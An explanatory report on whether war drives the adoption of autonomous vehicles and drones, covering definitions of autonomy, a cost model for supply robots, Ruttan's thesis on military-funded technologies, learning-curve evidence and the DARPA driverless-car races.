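# Does war drive the adoption of autonomous vehicles and drones?

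## What does it mean to say that autonomous vehicles and drones depend on war?

An autonomous vehicle steers itself for at least part of a journey. A drone is an aircraft with nobody aboard, though a pilot on the ground still flies most of them over a radio or cable link. Civilians use such machines to carry taxi passengers and survey crops, while armies use similar ones to scout, haul supplies and attack. Steckler (2026) reports in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that Russia and Ukraine now build millions of unmanned machines a year for their war. Waymo, the American driverless-taxi company, still limits its cars to roads it has checked beforehand. This contrast fits the older idea that these machines spread widely only when armies need them, because war brings money, buyers and a tolerance for failure that civilian markets lack.

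Karlyn Stanley, a researcher and lawyer at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, told a transport conference in Chicago in October 2016 that armies were moving to driverless vehicles "not for a return on investment, but for force protection". Stanley meant protecting soldiers who drive fuel and water through dangerous areas. McMahon, in *Behind Tesla's Headlines, The Military Drives Autonomous Vehicles*, also reported Stanley's guess that military use would "speed up deployment elsewhere", beginning with convoys of freight trucks.

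Michael Griffin, then the Pentagon's head of research, went further in April 2018, telling Congress that the Army would have self-driving vehicles in war zones before self-driving cars reached the streets, according to Military Times' *New Pentagon research chief is working on lasers, AI, hypersonic munitions* (2018). Transport Topics' *Pentagon Might Obtain Self-Driving Vehicles First* gives his reasons. Griffin attributed 52% of casualties in combat zones to the delivery of food, fuel and other supplies, and he thought driving would be easier there because there would be no pedestrians or road signs.

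The economist Daniel Gross comes closest to saying that little will happen without a war. He argues in *Comment on Scharre* that AI will change warfare only when whole systems of machines, people and routines change together, and that this "may wait until a crisis" forces the research and reorganisation. He quotes another economist, Vernon Ruttan, who wrote in 2006 that it takes "a major war, or the threat of major war" to mobilise the necessary money and talent. Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, is more guarded. He thinks the American military's obstacles to adopting AI will be hard to remove quickly "without an existential motivator", and that even a total war would leave some of them in place.

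### Invention, demonstration and adoption

These writers are mostly talking about use, but the evidence people offer is often about invention or demonstration, which come earlier. Invention means getting a machine to work at all. A demonstration shows it working on a chosen day in front of an audience. Adoption, the subject of this report, means regular use at scale.

The gaps between them can be wide. In April 2019 the US Army demonstrated its first ten driverless convoy trucks at Fort Bliss in Texas, and Axios' *The Army steps up its pace on self-driving cars* (2019) reported that such vehicles could enter service before self-driving cars reached city streets. Steckler draws on two political scientists to explain why moving from demonstration to wider use is slow. Michael Horowitz argues that the speed of adoption depends on how far an organisation can change itself as well as on money.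 Jeffrey Ding argues that a state gains military advantage from spreading a technology through its forces, which inventing it does not guarantee.

A military can use a technology heavily in war without adopting it. Arkin and Sukhatme (2015), in *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems*, reported that American soldiers and marines had used small scouting robots extensively and successfully in Iraq and Afghanistan, but the robots had not become standard equipment. The services had no common doctrine for the robots and bought them through procedures designed for tanks and planes.

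### Three versions of the claim

"War drives adoption" can mean three different things, and people who hold one version often argue for it with evidence that supports another.

The necessity version holds that wide adoption does not happen without war, so one clear peacetime case would refute it. Driverless taxis are an obvious candidate, and so are driverless machines in mines and on farms, whose owners, as Stanley pointed out, have compelling economic reasons to buy them. The military did pay for much of the early research, including the desert races that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, staged for driverless cars, but this concerns invention rather than adoption, and a defence ministry spending money in peacetime is not a war. Ruttan's wording is harder to refute because it also counts the threat of a major war. Great powers nearly always face some such threat, so if any threat counts,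 the claim fits almost every outcome and explains little. Gross lists the Covid-19 vaccines alongside radar and the atomic bomb, which suggests that the relevant condition is an emergency, of which war is one kind.

On the acceleration version, adoption would happen without war, but war makes it happen sooner. The business author Peter Hinssen takes this view in *War Does Have Its Benefits Too, Unfortunately*, where he notes that self-driving cars proved much harder than people expected, while military work is greatly speeding up autonomy. Nobody can observe the 2020s without the invasion of Ukraine, so testing this version means comparing adoption of the same machine before and after a war begins, or adoption by an army at war and a similar army at peace. If adoption is no faster in wartime, or if use collapses when the fighting ends, that would be evidence against this version.

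The claim would also be weaker if civilian industry mostly helped the army, rather than the reverse. At a U.S. House hearing in April 2018, Representative Larsen said that the government had controlled the development of the atomic bomb and the space programme, while the private sector was already driving AI. Stanley told Transport Topics that the military was "very eager to learn" from commercial work on self-driving. This is in slight tension with the 2016 prediction, though both could be true at different stages.

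The direction version is the most modest, and it can be true even if the other two are false. It is the claim that war changes what engineers build, whether or not it changes how soon anyone uses it. Bernard Theisen, an engineer at the Army's vehicle research centre in Michigan, said in Breaking Defense's *The Army's Got A Universal Robot Driver* (2019) that "our best day is their worst day", where "their" refers to civilian developers. Army designers assume that the vehicle will have no communications and perhaps no satellite positioning, and that the ground may have changed since the day before. *National Security Implications of Leadership in Autonomous Vehicles*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, likewise finds that civilian and military self-driving overlapped a good deal at first and then diverged, as passenger and combat aircraft do. Evidence against this version would be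 wartime machines with much the same sensors, prices and methods of control as civilian ones, or differences that vanish as the designs mature.

### Who is in control

Arkin and Sukhatme define autonomy as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input. Under this definition, a drone can be autonomous at one task, such as holding its height, while its pilot chooses where it goes.

A bomb-disposal robot is an example of remote control. A technician steers it from a safe distance and watches through its sensors. The Army's convoy trucks are partially autonomous. Two drivers in the first truck decide where to go, and about six unoccupied trucks follow it. A driverless taxi is the everyday example of full autonomy. It fits CSIS's description of a self-driving car as one that navigates without a driver operating or monitoring it, although Steckler notes that Waymo employs people in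 the United States and the Philippines who tell its cars how to get through difficult situations.

Weapons need a separate definition because what matters is who chooses the target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* examines the Pentagon's terms. Under them, an autonomous weapon is one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further human input. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. If a pilot picks out a tank and the drone's software carries on to that tank after the radio link fails, the drone is semi-autonomous. If it flies off with no target and finds a tank itself, it is an autonomous weapon.

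Real systems are harder to classify. Just Security describes the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission on its own, though its operators still make the final decision to attack. The same drone could count as autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on what its owner allows it to do. Autonomous weapons are also not entirely new. Israel's Harpy, which finds and destroys enemy radars, arguably met the Pentagon's definition in the early 1990s.

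The definitions may also change. They come from the Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which the president ordered the Pentagon to update in a memorandum of 5 June 2026. A week later Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary that he was concerned a rapid revision could endanger American and allied troops. He asked what would protect them if the revision shortened testing or weakened human judgement over the use of force.

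These distinctions matter for the evidence from Ukraine. A machine can be autonomous without being a weapon, as a driverless supply truck is. Most FPV drones, the small attack drones that a pilot flies through the drone's own camera, are not autonomous. Steckler stresses that the vast majority of unmanned machines in that war are far from autonomous. Hinssen says that the military is accelerating autonomy but concedes that most drones are still "First Person" machines. So the millions of drones at the front are good evidence that war spreads drones, but much weaker evidence that it spreads autonomy.

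### A decision rule for a supply trip

Stanley's "force protection" and Griffin's empty roads are both claims about costs, and a simple rule connects them. Someone moving supplies can send either a truck with a crew or a ground robot (a land vehicle with nobody aboard).

The crewed trip costs wages (*w*) plus the chance of a casualty (*p*) times the weight that the decision-maker gives to a casualty (*V*). The robot's trip costs its operation (*o*), plus the chance of losing it (*q*) times its price (*P*), plus the chance of a failure (*f*) times the harm that a failure does to other people (*H*). The robot goes when

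*o* + *qP* + *fH* < *w* + *pV*

All the numbers below are invented, and the amounts are in dollars per trip.

| | Peace | War |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 200 | 200 |
| Chance of a casualty × weight given to it | 1 in 10 million × 10 million = 1 | 1 in 500 × 10 million = 20,000 |
| Crewed truck, total | 201 | 20,200 |
| Robot's operation | 100 | 300 |
| Chance of losing the robot × its price | 1 in 100,000 × 200,000 = 2 | 1 in 20 × 200,000 = 10,000 |
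| Chance of failure × harm to others | 1 in 10,000 × 5 million = 500 | 1 in 100 × 20,000 = 200 |
| Robot, total | 602 | 10,500 |

In peacetime a crew makes the trip, almost entirely because a robot might harm bystanders. In war the robot makes the trip, even though it fails a hundred times as often as in peacetime and the enemy destroys it on one trip in twenty. The robot is still the better choice because the danger to the crew has become the largest cost in the table, and a failure on a nearly empty road hurts few people.

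However, the rule does not support the claim that war is necessary for adoption. Under the peacetime column, a robot ten times more reliable, failing once in 100,000 trips, has a total of 152, which is lower than the crew's. Taxi companies have improved reliability in this way. The original robot would also have a lower total than the crew, at 107, in a closed mine, where a failure might do $50,000 of harm on average.

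It does support the direction version. In the war column, the $200,000 robot is not worth sending if the enemy destroys it on more than about one trip in ten. A cruder $20,000 robot would cost $4,500 a trip even if the enemy destroyed one in five, and would still be slightly cheaper than the crewed truck if 98 in 100 were lost. An army under fire therefore has reason to prefer cheap machines it can afford to lose. Steckler expects the United States to do the same in a major war, using large numbers of cheaper, less capable systems instead of the most sophisticated ones.

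Two of the terms are judgements rather than facts about the road. If a government weights a casualty at 1 million instead of 10 million, the crewed trip costs 2,200 and the soldiers drive. Force protection is therefore a motive only for armies that care enough about losing soldiers. The harm term can also fall because fewer people are near the road or because the army cares less about those who are. Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force general who teaches law, told Transport Topics that the military would still have to show that autonomous vehicles did not put civilians at excessive risk. Stanley added that American forces would face different regulations in each country they entered.

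### How war could change the terms

War could alter these terms through at least five channels, of which research money is the most familiar. Gross argues that because failure in a crisis would be so damaging, governments release public funds and become willing to pay for several attempts at once, which would look wasteful in ordinary times. Guaranteed purchases can lower the robot's price, since a manufacturer with a large, certain order can build for volume. Griffin told the House hearing that private investors tend to invest where they see the Pentagon spending. A government at peace can also fund research and guarantee purchases, so neither channel by itself makes war necessary.

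Looser safety rules let an army use a machine while its failure rate is still high. Griffin complained at the same hearing of a culture of "risk-avoidance, fear of failure", and said that breaking hardware is often the quickest way to a working system. But Steckler doubts that any commander would field equipment that put the army's own troops at unacceptable risk. Fast feedback from users then brings the failure rate down. Steckler says that American drones did badly in Ukraine early on, and that the companies that succeeded were ones that developed and tested their machines on the battlefield.

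A shortage of soldiers makes it harder to send a crew, regardless of how the government views casualties. Arkin and Sukhatme write that autonomy is attractive partly because one soldier can do the work of many and a government may avoid conscription. Remote control helps much less with a shortage, because a robot that needs its own operator takes a soldier out of danger without freeing that soldier for other work. Machines reduce the number of soldiers needed only when one person can run several of them, and Steckler finds that this has yet to happen in Ukraine.

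## Did earlier technologies need a war to spread?

Research money and guaranteed orders are the two channels with the longest history. Vernon Ruttan, whom Gross quotes on the need for a major war or the threat of one, based the best-known historical argument on them. *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (Ruttan, 2006) is a lecture that condenses a book of the same title. He says he took up the subject "with considerable reluctance", after noticing how often the armed forces had paid for the technologies he had studied.

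Ruttan's lecture covers general-purpose technologies, which many industries use and which raise productivity across an economy: aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the internet and space. In each case, he argues, the American military and related agencies funded research that would take decades to become profitable, longer than private investors would wait, and then bought the early, expensive products in quantity. He especially emphasizes these purchases because they drove new technologies "rapidly down their learning curves" until civilians could afford them.

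Despite its title, Ruttan's book mostly argues that the military sped up technologies that would have arrived anyway. Ruttan says that without the military, commercial development would have been "substantially delayed". He makes an exception for nuclear power. *Review article*, by the economist Jurgen Brauer (2007), quotes the book as saying that nobody would have developed nuclear power without military demand. Ruttan also gives two counterexamples to the claim that new technologies generally need the military. Private companies created the electricity industry, which he credits with close to half of American productivity growth between the early 1920s and the late 1950s, and civilian agencies and foundations paid for nearly all the early research behind biotechnology.

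### How a large order lowers the price

A learning curve describes how the cost of making something falls as its makers gain experience. Theodore Wright, who later ran American aircraft production in the Second World War, proposed in 1936 that the cost of an aeroplane falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubles. If *c*(*n*) is the cost of the *n*th unit, then

*c*(*n*) = *c*(1) × *n*^(−*b*)

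With *b* = 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, which is roughly what Wright observed.

Suppose the thousandth copy of a drone costs $10,000 to make, and farmers will pay at most $3,500. If the cost falls 20% each time cumulative production doubles, the 2,000th drone costs $8,000, the 4,000th costs $6,400 and the 32,000th costs about $3,300. The company cannot reach that volume by selling to farmers, because they will not buy at the early prices. An army that orders 31,000 drones would bring the cost below the farmers' limit. According to Ruttan, the Pentagon was this kind of customer.

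However, the order might only bring the date forward. Suppose the drone's cost also falls by 5% a year for outside reasons, such as cheaper batteries. Then it would drop below $3,500 after 21 years even without the army's order.

Learning curves are also hard to measure, because low prices cause high sales as well as result from them. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) avoided this problem in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* by studying American production in the Second World War, when orders depended mainly on battlefield needs. Monthly output of Ford's M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 in September 1943 and then dropped sharply, but the labour needed for each car kept falling, so accumulated experience seems to have mattered more than the current rate of production.

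Across data on labour hours, unit costs and contract prices, Lafond and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in costs to experience and half to the passage of time. Once they allowed for time, a doubling of output cut labour hours by about 14% in data that came mostly from aircraft, but cut unit costs by only about 4% across more than 500 military products. At 4% per doubling, the army's order would bring the invented drone down to about $8,200, and the farmers still would not buy it. A large order therefore helps, but Ruttan's mechanism needs a product whose costs fall steeply as output grows. Wartime factories also mostly built fixed designs, so the results are a less certain guide to machines that change with every batch.

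Some evidence suggests that wartime orders work better than ordinary ones. In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki (2023) studied American aircraft plants in the same war. The government tended to send orders to plants it expected to deliver quickly, so in a simple comparison, efficiency the plants already had would look like an effect of demand. To isolate the effect of demand on each plant, Ilzetzki used the national output of the same broad type of aircraft at all the other plants. A shift from fighters to bombers, for example, reflected military strategy rather than the merits of any one bomber plant.

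Each extra 1% of demand raised the average plant's productivity by about a third of a percent. In the year after demand rose, productivity grew 60% to 100% faster at plants already near capacity than at plants with room to spare. The plants near capacity also subcontracted more work and were better at limiting absenteeism, and there is suggestive evidence that they were quicker to replace nearly handmade production with production lines. A peacetime government that spread the same orders over ten years would not strain its suppliers this way. In principle, any sudden, very large order would create the same strain, but few governments place such orders without a war.

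### Aircraft

The jet airliner is the case that best supports Ruttan here, although lower costs for bombers do not guarantee that civilians will fly. Boeing's engineers were considering a jet airliner in the late 1940s, but it was doubtful whether early sales would cover the cost of development. According to Ruttan, an Air Force contract for a jet tanker to refuel B-52 bombers in flight solved the financing problem, and the airliner became the Boeing 707. After losing a 1965 competition to design a large military transport, Boeing used its design as the starting point for the 747.

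The first decades of flight fit the claim less well. In Nintil's *Is war necessary for economic growth?* (2015), José Luis Ricón reviews Ruttan's aviation chapter and stresses that private enthusiasts did most of the early work, which Ruttan accepts. The First World War then created enormous demand. American factories made 14,020 aircraft in 1918, all but 29 of them military. Wartime adoption collapsed when the fighting ended and left very little civilian aviation behind. In 1920 the factories made 328 aircraft, of which 72 were civilian.

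According to Ruttan, demand from the Army and from the Post Office, which wanted planes for airmail, kept the aircraft industry going in the 1920s. Ricón thinks the First World War's lasting effect came through NACA, the American government's aeronautics research body, founded in 1915. Most of NACA's research before the Second World War was dual-use, meaning it improved both civilian and military planes.

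Armed forces were also slow to see the value of the jet engine. NACA dismissed jets in 1923 because of their fuel and maintenance costs. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both started work with their own resources, and the British Air Ministry at first judged Whittle's proposal too radical. Military money mattered more once the engine worked. Almost all the aircraft that American factories built during the Second World War came from pre-war designs, which Ricón attributes to wartime conservatism.

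Brauer suggests that this money may even have pushed aviation in the wrong direction. German airships had carried about 40,000 passengers by 1914, and he thinks they lost out to aeroplanes because they were easy targets for searchlights and guns. Airships are so slow that they seem unlikely to have beaten the jet otherwise. But the example illustrates the direction version of the claim, since war put airships at a disadvantage because of a weakness that hardly mattered to paying passengers.

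### Transistors, chips and computers

Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company, made the first working transistor in December 1947 while trying to improve communication equipment. This was civilian research in peacetime, but the Army soon became involved. Ruttan reports that by 1953 the Signal Corps, the Army's communications branch, was funding about half of Bell's transistor development. It also underwrote a large transistor factory in Pennsylvania and subsidised plants at four other companies. Defence and related buyers still accounted for almost 80% of semiconductor sales in 1960.

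Integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one piece of silicon, show more clearly what happened next. History of Computer Communications reproduces figures for American shipments, in millions of dollars. The column for other buyers is the difference.

| Year | Total | Federal government | Other buyers | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
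| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

Integrated circuits are probably the best evidence in Ruttan's favour. The US government was the only buyer at first. The guidance computer for the Minuteman nuclear missile and the computer for the Apollo moon landings drove the early market. Within six years, other customers were buying nearly twice as much as the government.

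Robert Noyce, who ran the semiconductor division at Fairchild, an early maker of these circuits, described the same effect from the seller's side. In *Integrated circuits in military equipment*, he wrote that an initial $2 million of government money had grown into about $100 million of research spending, most of it by companies. He added that military interest gave suppliers a reason to finish development and build up production. Fairchild was selling to this market, so he had some interest in praising it, but the shipment figures support his account.

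However, neither Minuteman nor Apollo was a response to fighting. The government's share fell from 72% to 37% between 1965 and 1968, while the Vietnam War was escalating rapidly.

An actual war did matter for the spread of computers. Ruttan says the Korean War led IBM to enter the commercial computer market with a machine it first called the Defense Calculator. Work on SAGE, an Air Force network for detecting enemy aircraft, then helped persuade IBM to build a fully transistorised commercial computer. Brauer points out that digital computers were invented before the American military paid for its own: Konrad Zuse in Germany and John Atanasoff and Clifford Berry in the United States had working machines by 1941.

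Selling to the military can also make a company worse at selling to anyone else. Thomas Heinrich, who studied Silicon Valley's early military contractors, found that demand for customised equipment encouraged them to specialise and produce in small batches. Many did well for most of the Cold War, then struggled when defence markets shrank in the late 1980s. Ruttan describes a similar case at Cray Research. Its supercomputers dominated high-end military computing until the Cold War ended, when Seymour Cray could not find a market for his newest machine.

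### The internet and nuclear power

The gap between invention and adoption is widest for the internet. The Pentagon's research agency, then called ARPA, started a computer network in the late 1960s and demonstrated it in Washington in October 1972, which Ruttan says convinced sceptics in the computer and telephone industries. But neither the sponsors nor the designers expected that the network would take another quarter of a century to reach its potential, or that people would use it mainly for personal and commercial email. Mass use began in the mid-1990s, after the Cold War, as the government finished handing the network to private operators and Netscape released an easy-to-use browser. The military deserves much of the credit for inventing and demonstrating the network, but hardly any for its adoption.

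Ruttan estimates that without military support the network would have come at least a decade later. Brauer doubts this because Joseph Licklider, whose ideas inspired the project, published them in 1960, two years before ARPA hired him, and scientists would have wanted to connect their computers anyway. The National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, took over part of the network research in the 1980s, and Brauer asks why it could not have received the funding from the start.

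It probably could have done the work, but Congress might not have given it the money. Ruttan describes several attempts to set up civilian technology programmes after 1965, most of which struggled for political support outside health and agriculture.

Nuclear power is almost the reverse case. The wartime bomb project created the technology, and in 1950 the Navy chose a light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water as its coolant, for its first nuclear submarine. That choice led directly to the reactor at the Shippingport power station in Pennsylvania. By the mid-1960s experiments with other designs had ended and light-water reactors were the industry standard, so a submarine's requirements shaped civilian reactors. But worries about safety, health and the environment stopped the American expansion by the end of the 1970s, and Ruttan says the 1960s designs were no longer commercially viable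 for reasons of engineering and cost. He may be right that nobody would have invented nuclear power without the military, but military backing could not make utilities keep building reactors.

### Would it have happened anyway?

Each of these histories depends on a guess about what would have happened otherwise. Brauer thinks Ruttan's guesses rest on thin evidence. He says the book relies heavily on secondary sources, barely covers work outside the United States, and never examines technologies that moved from civilian to military use, such as the shipping container and modern pharmaceuticals. The book also gives little attention to unsuccessful military spending. Ruttan himself acknowledged that the Strategic Defense Initiative, the 1980s missile-defence programme known as "Star Wars", had produced no general-purpose technology.

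The economic historian Robert Higgs raised the same problem in a 2006 review, reprinted by Mises Wire as *Higgs on Government Programs and Economic Growth*. Higgs thinks Ruttan picked his cases because he already knew the government had played a large part in them. If so, the cases can show how military buying helps a technology, but not how often it does, or how many technologies spread without it. In the book, Ruttan argues that careful histories are, for now, better than statistical methods at capturing how technologies build on one another. That may be true, but a history can establish who placed the first order and still leave open what would have happened without it.

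Brauer's alternatives are not much better supported. He calls it "inconceivable" that mass production with interchangeable parts would not have become standard anyway, and cites Dutch shipbuilders and clockmakers who used such parts before the American armouries did. These precedents are good evidence that the military did not invent the method, but weaker evidence of how quickly factories would have adopted it without large gun orders.

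Higgs also argues that the book is really about government subsidy and purchasing rather than war. On this view the military label is "almost incidental", and the same money from a civilian ministry would have the same effect. This seems right about the economics, but Higgs concedes that the American government has historically raised its largest sums for research in connection with the military. The remaining case for necessity is therefore political. Perhaps only the fear of an enemy persuades voters and legislators to pay. Ruttan himself says that the next such effort "may" require a major war or the threat of one. Higgs, who favours free markets, would rather that governments did not make the effort at all, and complains that nobody has worked out whether the past efforts were worth their cost.

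The economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2015), argues in *War and Technological Progress* that war makes development urgent at the expense of research. Penicillin, nuclear energy, computers and jets all advanced rapidly in the Second World War, but the underlying research came from the 1920s and 1930s. War also moves scientists to work with little value outside the military, and it kills some of them, such as Henry Moseley, a leading British physicist who died at Gallipoli in 1915. It destroys inventions too. Allied bombs wrecked Zuse's early computers, and his work stopped for years.

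One of Quiggin's readers objected that pre-war research was far too small to supply the resources for wartime development, which came mostly from lower consumption and postponed investment. Another thought that societies spend too little on science in normal times, so war brings them closer to the right amount. Even if both are correct, Quiggin could still be right about the scientists. Ruttan supports him with the example of a 1965 federal programme to bring technical advice to small and medium-sized businesses, which lost its funding because of the Vietnam War.

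But Quiggin's argument partly supports the idea that war drives adoption. If war pushes existing research into mass production, it speeds up adoption, at least by the armed forces. The harm is to later inventions, which have less research to draw on.

### Measuring the effect of military research

Several economists have tried to use comparisons, rather than guesses, to work out what would have happened without a war. Gross, who thinks that military AI may have to wait for a crisis, and Bhaven Sampat studied the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which ran the American government's wartime research effort. NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* summarises an early version of the study. The office signed more than 2,200 contracts, worth about $7.4 billion in today's money, and more than doubled the government's previous spending on scientific research.

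Gross and Sampat compared how patenting changed after the war in fields and counties that received a lot of this money and in those that received little. They also compared American patents with British and French ones in the same fields. By 1970, American patenting in the fields the office had supported was more than 50% higher than in Britain or France.

Within the United States, patenting in the heavily funded places surged during the war, fell back to its old level when the war ended, and then began a long rise. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *The roots of US innovation clusters* (2024), Gross gives the example of Middlesex County, Massachusetts, home of MIT's wartime radar laboratory. Annual patenting there roughly doubled, dropped, and then grew steadily, while patenting in other counties in the state stayed fairly flat. Gross says the funded places were already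 more inventive before the war but were not growing faster, so a pre-existing trend does not explain the difference.

This is good evidence that wartime research can have long effects on invention. It is weaker evidence about adoption, since a patent records an idea whether or not anyone uses it. However, in communications and electronics manufacturing, places with twice as many patents from the wartime programme had 60% to 65% more employment in the 1970s, which suggests that factories were making products that people bought. The wartime contracts may not explain all of the difference, because the Cold War brought more military money to some of the same places, including the Air Force's SAGE project at MIT. Sampat also warns against generalising from what was probably the largest single shock to federal research funding in American history.

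*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) examines whether government-funded defence research, in more ordinary times, replaces research that companies would have paid for themselves or encourages them to do more. Because a government might favour industries that are about to grow anyway, the paper uses predicted changes in defence research, which depend less on an industry's commercial prospects. Using data on industries across OECD countries and on individual French firms, it finds that defence research increases private research and that productivity grows as a result.

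A study of the whole American economy is less encouraging. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) examined the effects of major changes in the research budgets of five federal agencies since the Second World War. Increases in civilian research raised business productivity after about eight to fifteen years, with an estimated return of 140% to 210%. The study found little evidence of a lasting gain from defence research within fifteen years, though the estimates were too imprecise to be conclusive. Private research rose after an increase in defence research but later fell back.

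These results are less contradictory than they look. Moretti and colleagues can detect gains within particular industries that are too small or too scattered to appear in national figures. Fieldhouse and Mertens suggest that military secrecy may limit how much others benefit, and note that defence money goes more to developing products than to basic research. They also accept that the benefits might take longer to appear. The internet is consistent with this, since its mass use came more than twenty years after ARPA's demonstration, and a fifteen-year window would have missed it.

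None of these studies counts users, but business productivity is a rough, indirect sign of adoption because a technology cannot make companies more productive unless they use it. By that measure, civilian research has a better record than military research.

### Preparing for war and fighting one

Most of Ruttan's evidence comes from the Cold War, a long period when the United States spent heavily on preparing for war whether or not its soldiers were fighting. Boeing's tanker, SAGE, the early market for integrated circuits and ARPA's network all date from this period. He links the Second World War to the atomic bomb and the Army's first electronic computer, which did not appear until 1946, and the Korean War to IBM's Defense Calculator and purchases of military jets. His cases are therefore much better evidence for the effect of decades of high military budgets than for the effect of combat.

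Ruttan argued in 2006 that those decades were unlikely to return, because the armed forces had turned to short-term, tactical needs after the Cold War and had less reason to invest in large scientific projects. The Pentagon had also stopped trying to keep rival suppliers in business, and mergers cut the number of its largest contractors from fifteen in 1993 to four in 1996. He also doubted that private companies would fill the gap, because they rarely have investors who will wait ten or twenty years. He predicted half a century of small improvements and slower growth.

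AI is a problem for this prediction. DARPA had supported AI research since the early 1960s, which fits his account of the early stages, but private companies were leading its development by the time of the 2018 House hearing. Self-driving cars, which were funded first by the military and later by private investors, are a later test of the same prediction.

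## Did the military create the self-driving car?

Self-driving vehicles were at first many years away from making money, and Ruttan thought private investors would not fund that kind of project. The American military paid for much of the early work. In October 2000, the U.S. Congress set a goal in *Public Law 106–398* that one third of operational ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015. It set a similar goal for 2010 for aircraft that strike deep inside enemy territory.

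Congress's goal for 2015 was more modest than having a third of the Army's vehicles drive themselves, which is how people often describe it. The goal covered only vehicles that the Army would buy through the Future Combat System, a planned family of new equipment, so existing tanks and trucks didn't count. It also accepted remote control, so the Army could have met it without any autonomy. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is right that the Army missed the goal, although it loosely describes the target as 30% of all Army vehicles. The Army had no such fleet by 2015 because the Pentagon had cancelled the Future Combat System in 2009.

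Congress passed the law almost a year before the attacks of September 2001, so legislators were not responding to the fighting in Afghanistan or Iraq. They reserved $100 million for DARPA to work with the armed services on demonstrating unmanned combat aircraft and ground vehicles. DARPA's most influential work on driverless vehicles cost much less.

### The DARPA races

In March 2004 DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle could drive itself fastest along about 150 miles of desert tracks between Barstow, California, and Primm, Nevada. Nobody could ride in the vehicles or steer them remotely. No vehicle finished. Sandstorm, a converted Humvee from Carnegie Mellon University, got furthest, covering 7.32 miles before it got stuck on a rock after a hairpin bend. DARPA kept the money and announced a second race with a $2 million prize.

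The vehicles improved greatly over the next 19 months. In October 2005, 22 of the 23 finalists passed the 7.32-mile mark, and five completed the 132-mile course. Stanley, a Volkswagen from Stanford University, won in 6 hours and 54 minutes, and Carnegie Mellon's two vehicles finished 11 and 20 minutes later. A team from an insurance company near New Orleans came fourth, a few weeks after Hurricane Katrina. The fifth finisher was TerraMax, a 30,000-pound truck from Oshkosh, which builds trucks for the Army. It spent the night idling on the course and finished the next day, outside the ten-hour limit.

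DARPA held the third race, the Urban Challenge, in November 2007 at a former air force base in Victorville, California. Vehicles had six hours to drive 60 miles through a mock city while obeying traffic laws and merging with other vehicles. Six vehicles finished. Tartan Racing, a partnership between Carnegie Mellon and General Motors, won with a Chevrolet called Boss that averaged about 14 miles per hour. Stanford came second. The mock city had no pedestrians or traffic lights, so even the winning car was far from ready to work as a taxi.

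DARPA paid $5.5 million in prizes for the 2005 and 2007 races and gave 11 of the 2007 teams $1 million each towards their costs, for a total of $16.5 million, not counting the expense of running the events.

Michael Griffin later explained why this way of spending money can work, although he was not talking about the races. He told a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in April 2018 that the Pentagon normally has "requirements and capabilities backwards". Officials must specify what a machine should do before anyone builds one, so they ask only for what they already know is possible. For the races, DARPA set a course and left the design to the teams, so officials did not have to decide in advance whether cameras, radar or lasers were the right way to find a road.

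### What the teams learned

Laser rangefinders, or lidars, turned out to be the most useful sensors. A lidar sends out a pulse of light and times the echo. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has travelled about 60 metres, to an object 30 metres away and back. Stanley had five lidars on its roof, each of which scanned a line across the ground ahead. As the car moved forward, its software joined these lines into a map of the terrain.

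A small error in the estimate of the car's tilt can make flat ground look like an obstacle, so Stanford's software treated every height measurement as uncertain. To tune the software, the team recorded a person driving and assumed that any ground the wheels had rolled over was safe.

Stanley's lasers could judge only a short stretch of ground, which would have kept the car slow. So the software used the patch the lasers had found drivable as a sample of what the road looked like, and searched the camera's picture for similar ground further away. Because it kept replacing the sample, the method still worked when the surface changed from gravel to dried mud.

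After 2005, David Hall, an engineer who had entered the race, built a lidar with 64 lasers on a spinning head. It measured distances in every direction instead of along a single line. Five of the six vehicles that finished the Urban Challenge carried one, and spinning lidars later became common on robotaxis.

The teams also found that a good map makes driving much easier. DARPA's maps for the 2007 race marked the roads with widely spaced points, and Tartan Racing filled in extra points between them so that Boss's map showed more accurately where each lane ran. Robotaxi companies took this much further by making detailed maps in advance, which their cars compare with what the sensors detect. This is one reason Waymo operates only on roads it has already checked.

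City driving also needed more elaborate planning. In the desert, vehicles met one another only when overtaking, so the software mainly had to keep the vehicle on the track and avoid rocks. Boss split the planning among three levels of software. The top level chose which roads to take. The middle level handled traffic rules, such as whose turn it was at a four-way stop. The lowest level worked out many possible paths for the next few seconds and picked one that was smooth and hit nothing.

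### Research before the races

Much of this was new, but cars that steered themselves already existed. Japanese engineers tested one in 1977. By 1987, Ernst Dickmanns in Germany had built a van that could drive itself along an empty motorway at about 60 miles per hour. In 1995 his group's Mercedes travelled more than 1,000 miles from Munich to Denmark and back in ordinary traffic. The computer was in control for about 95% of the way, with a driver ready to take over. Prometheus, a large research programme run by European carmakers and governments, supported this work. A few years later, an Italian project called ARGO ran similar long trips.

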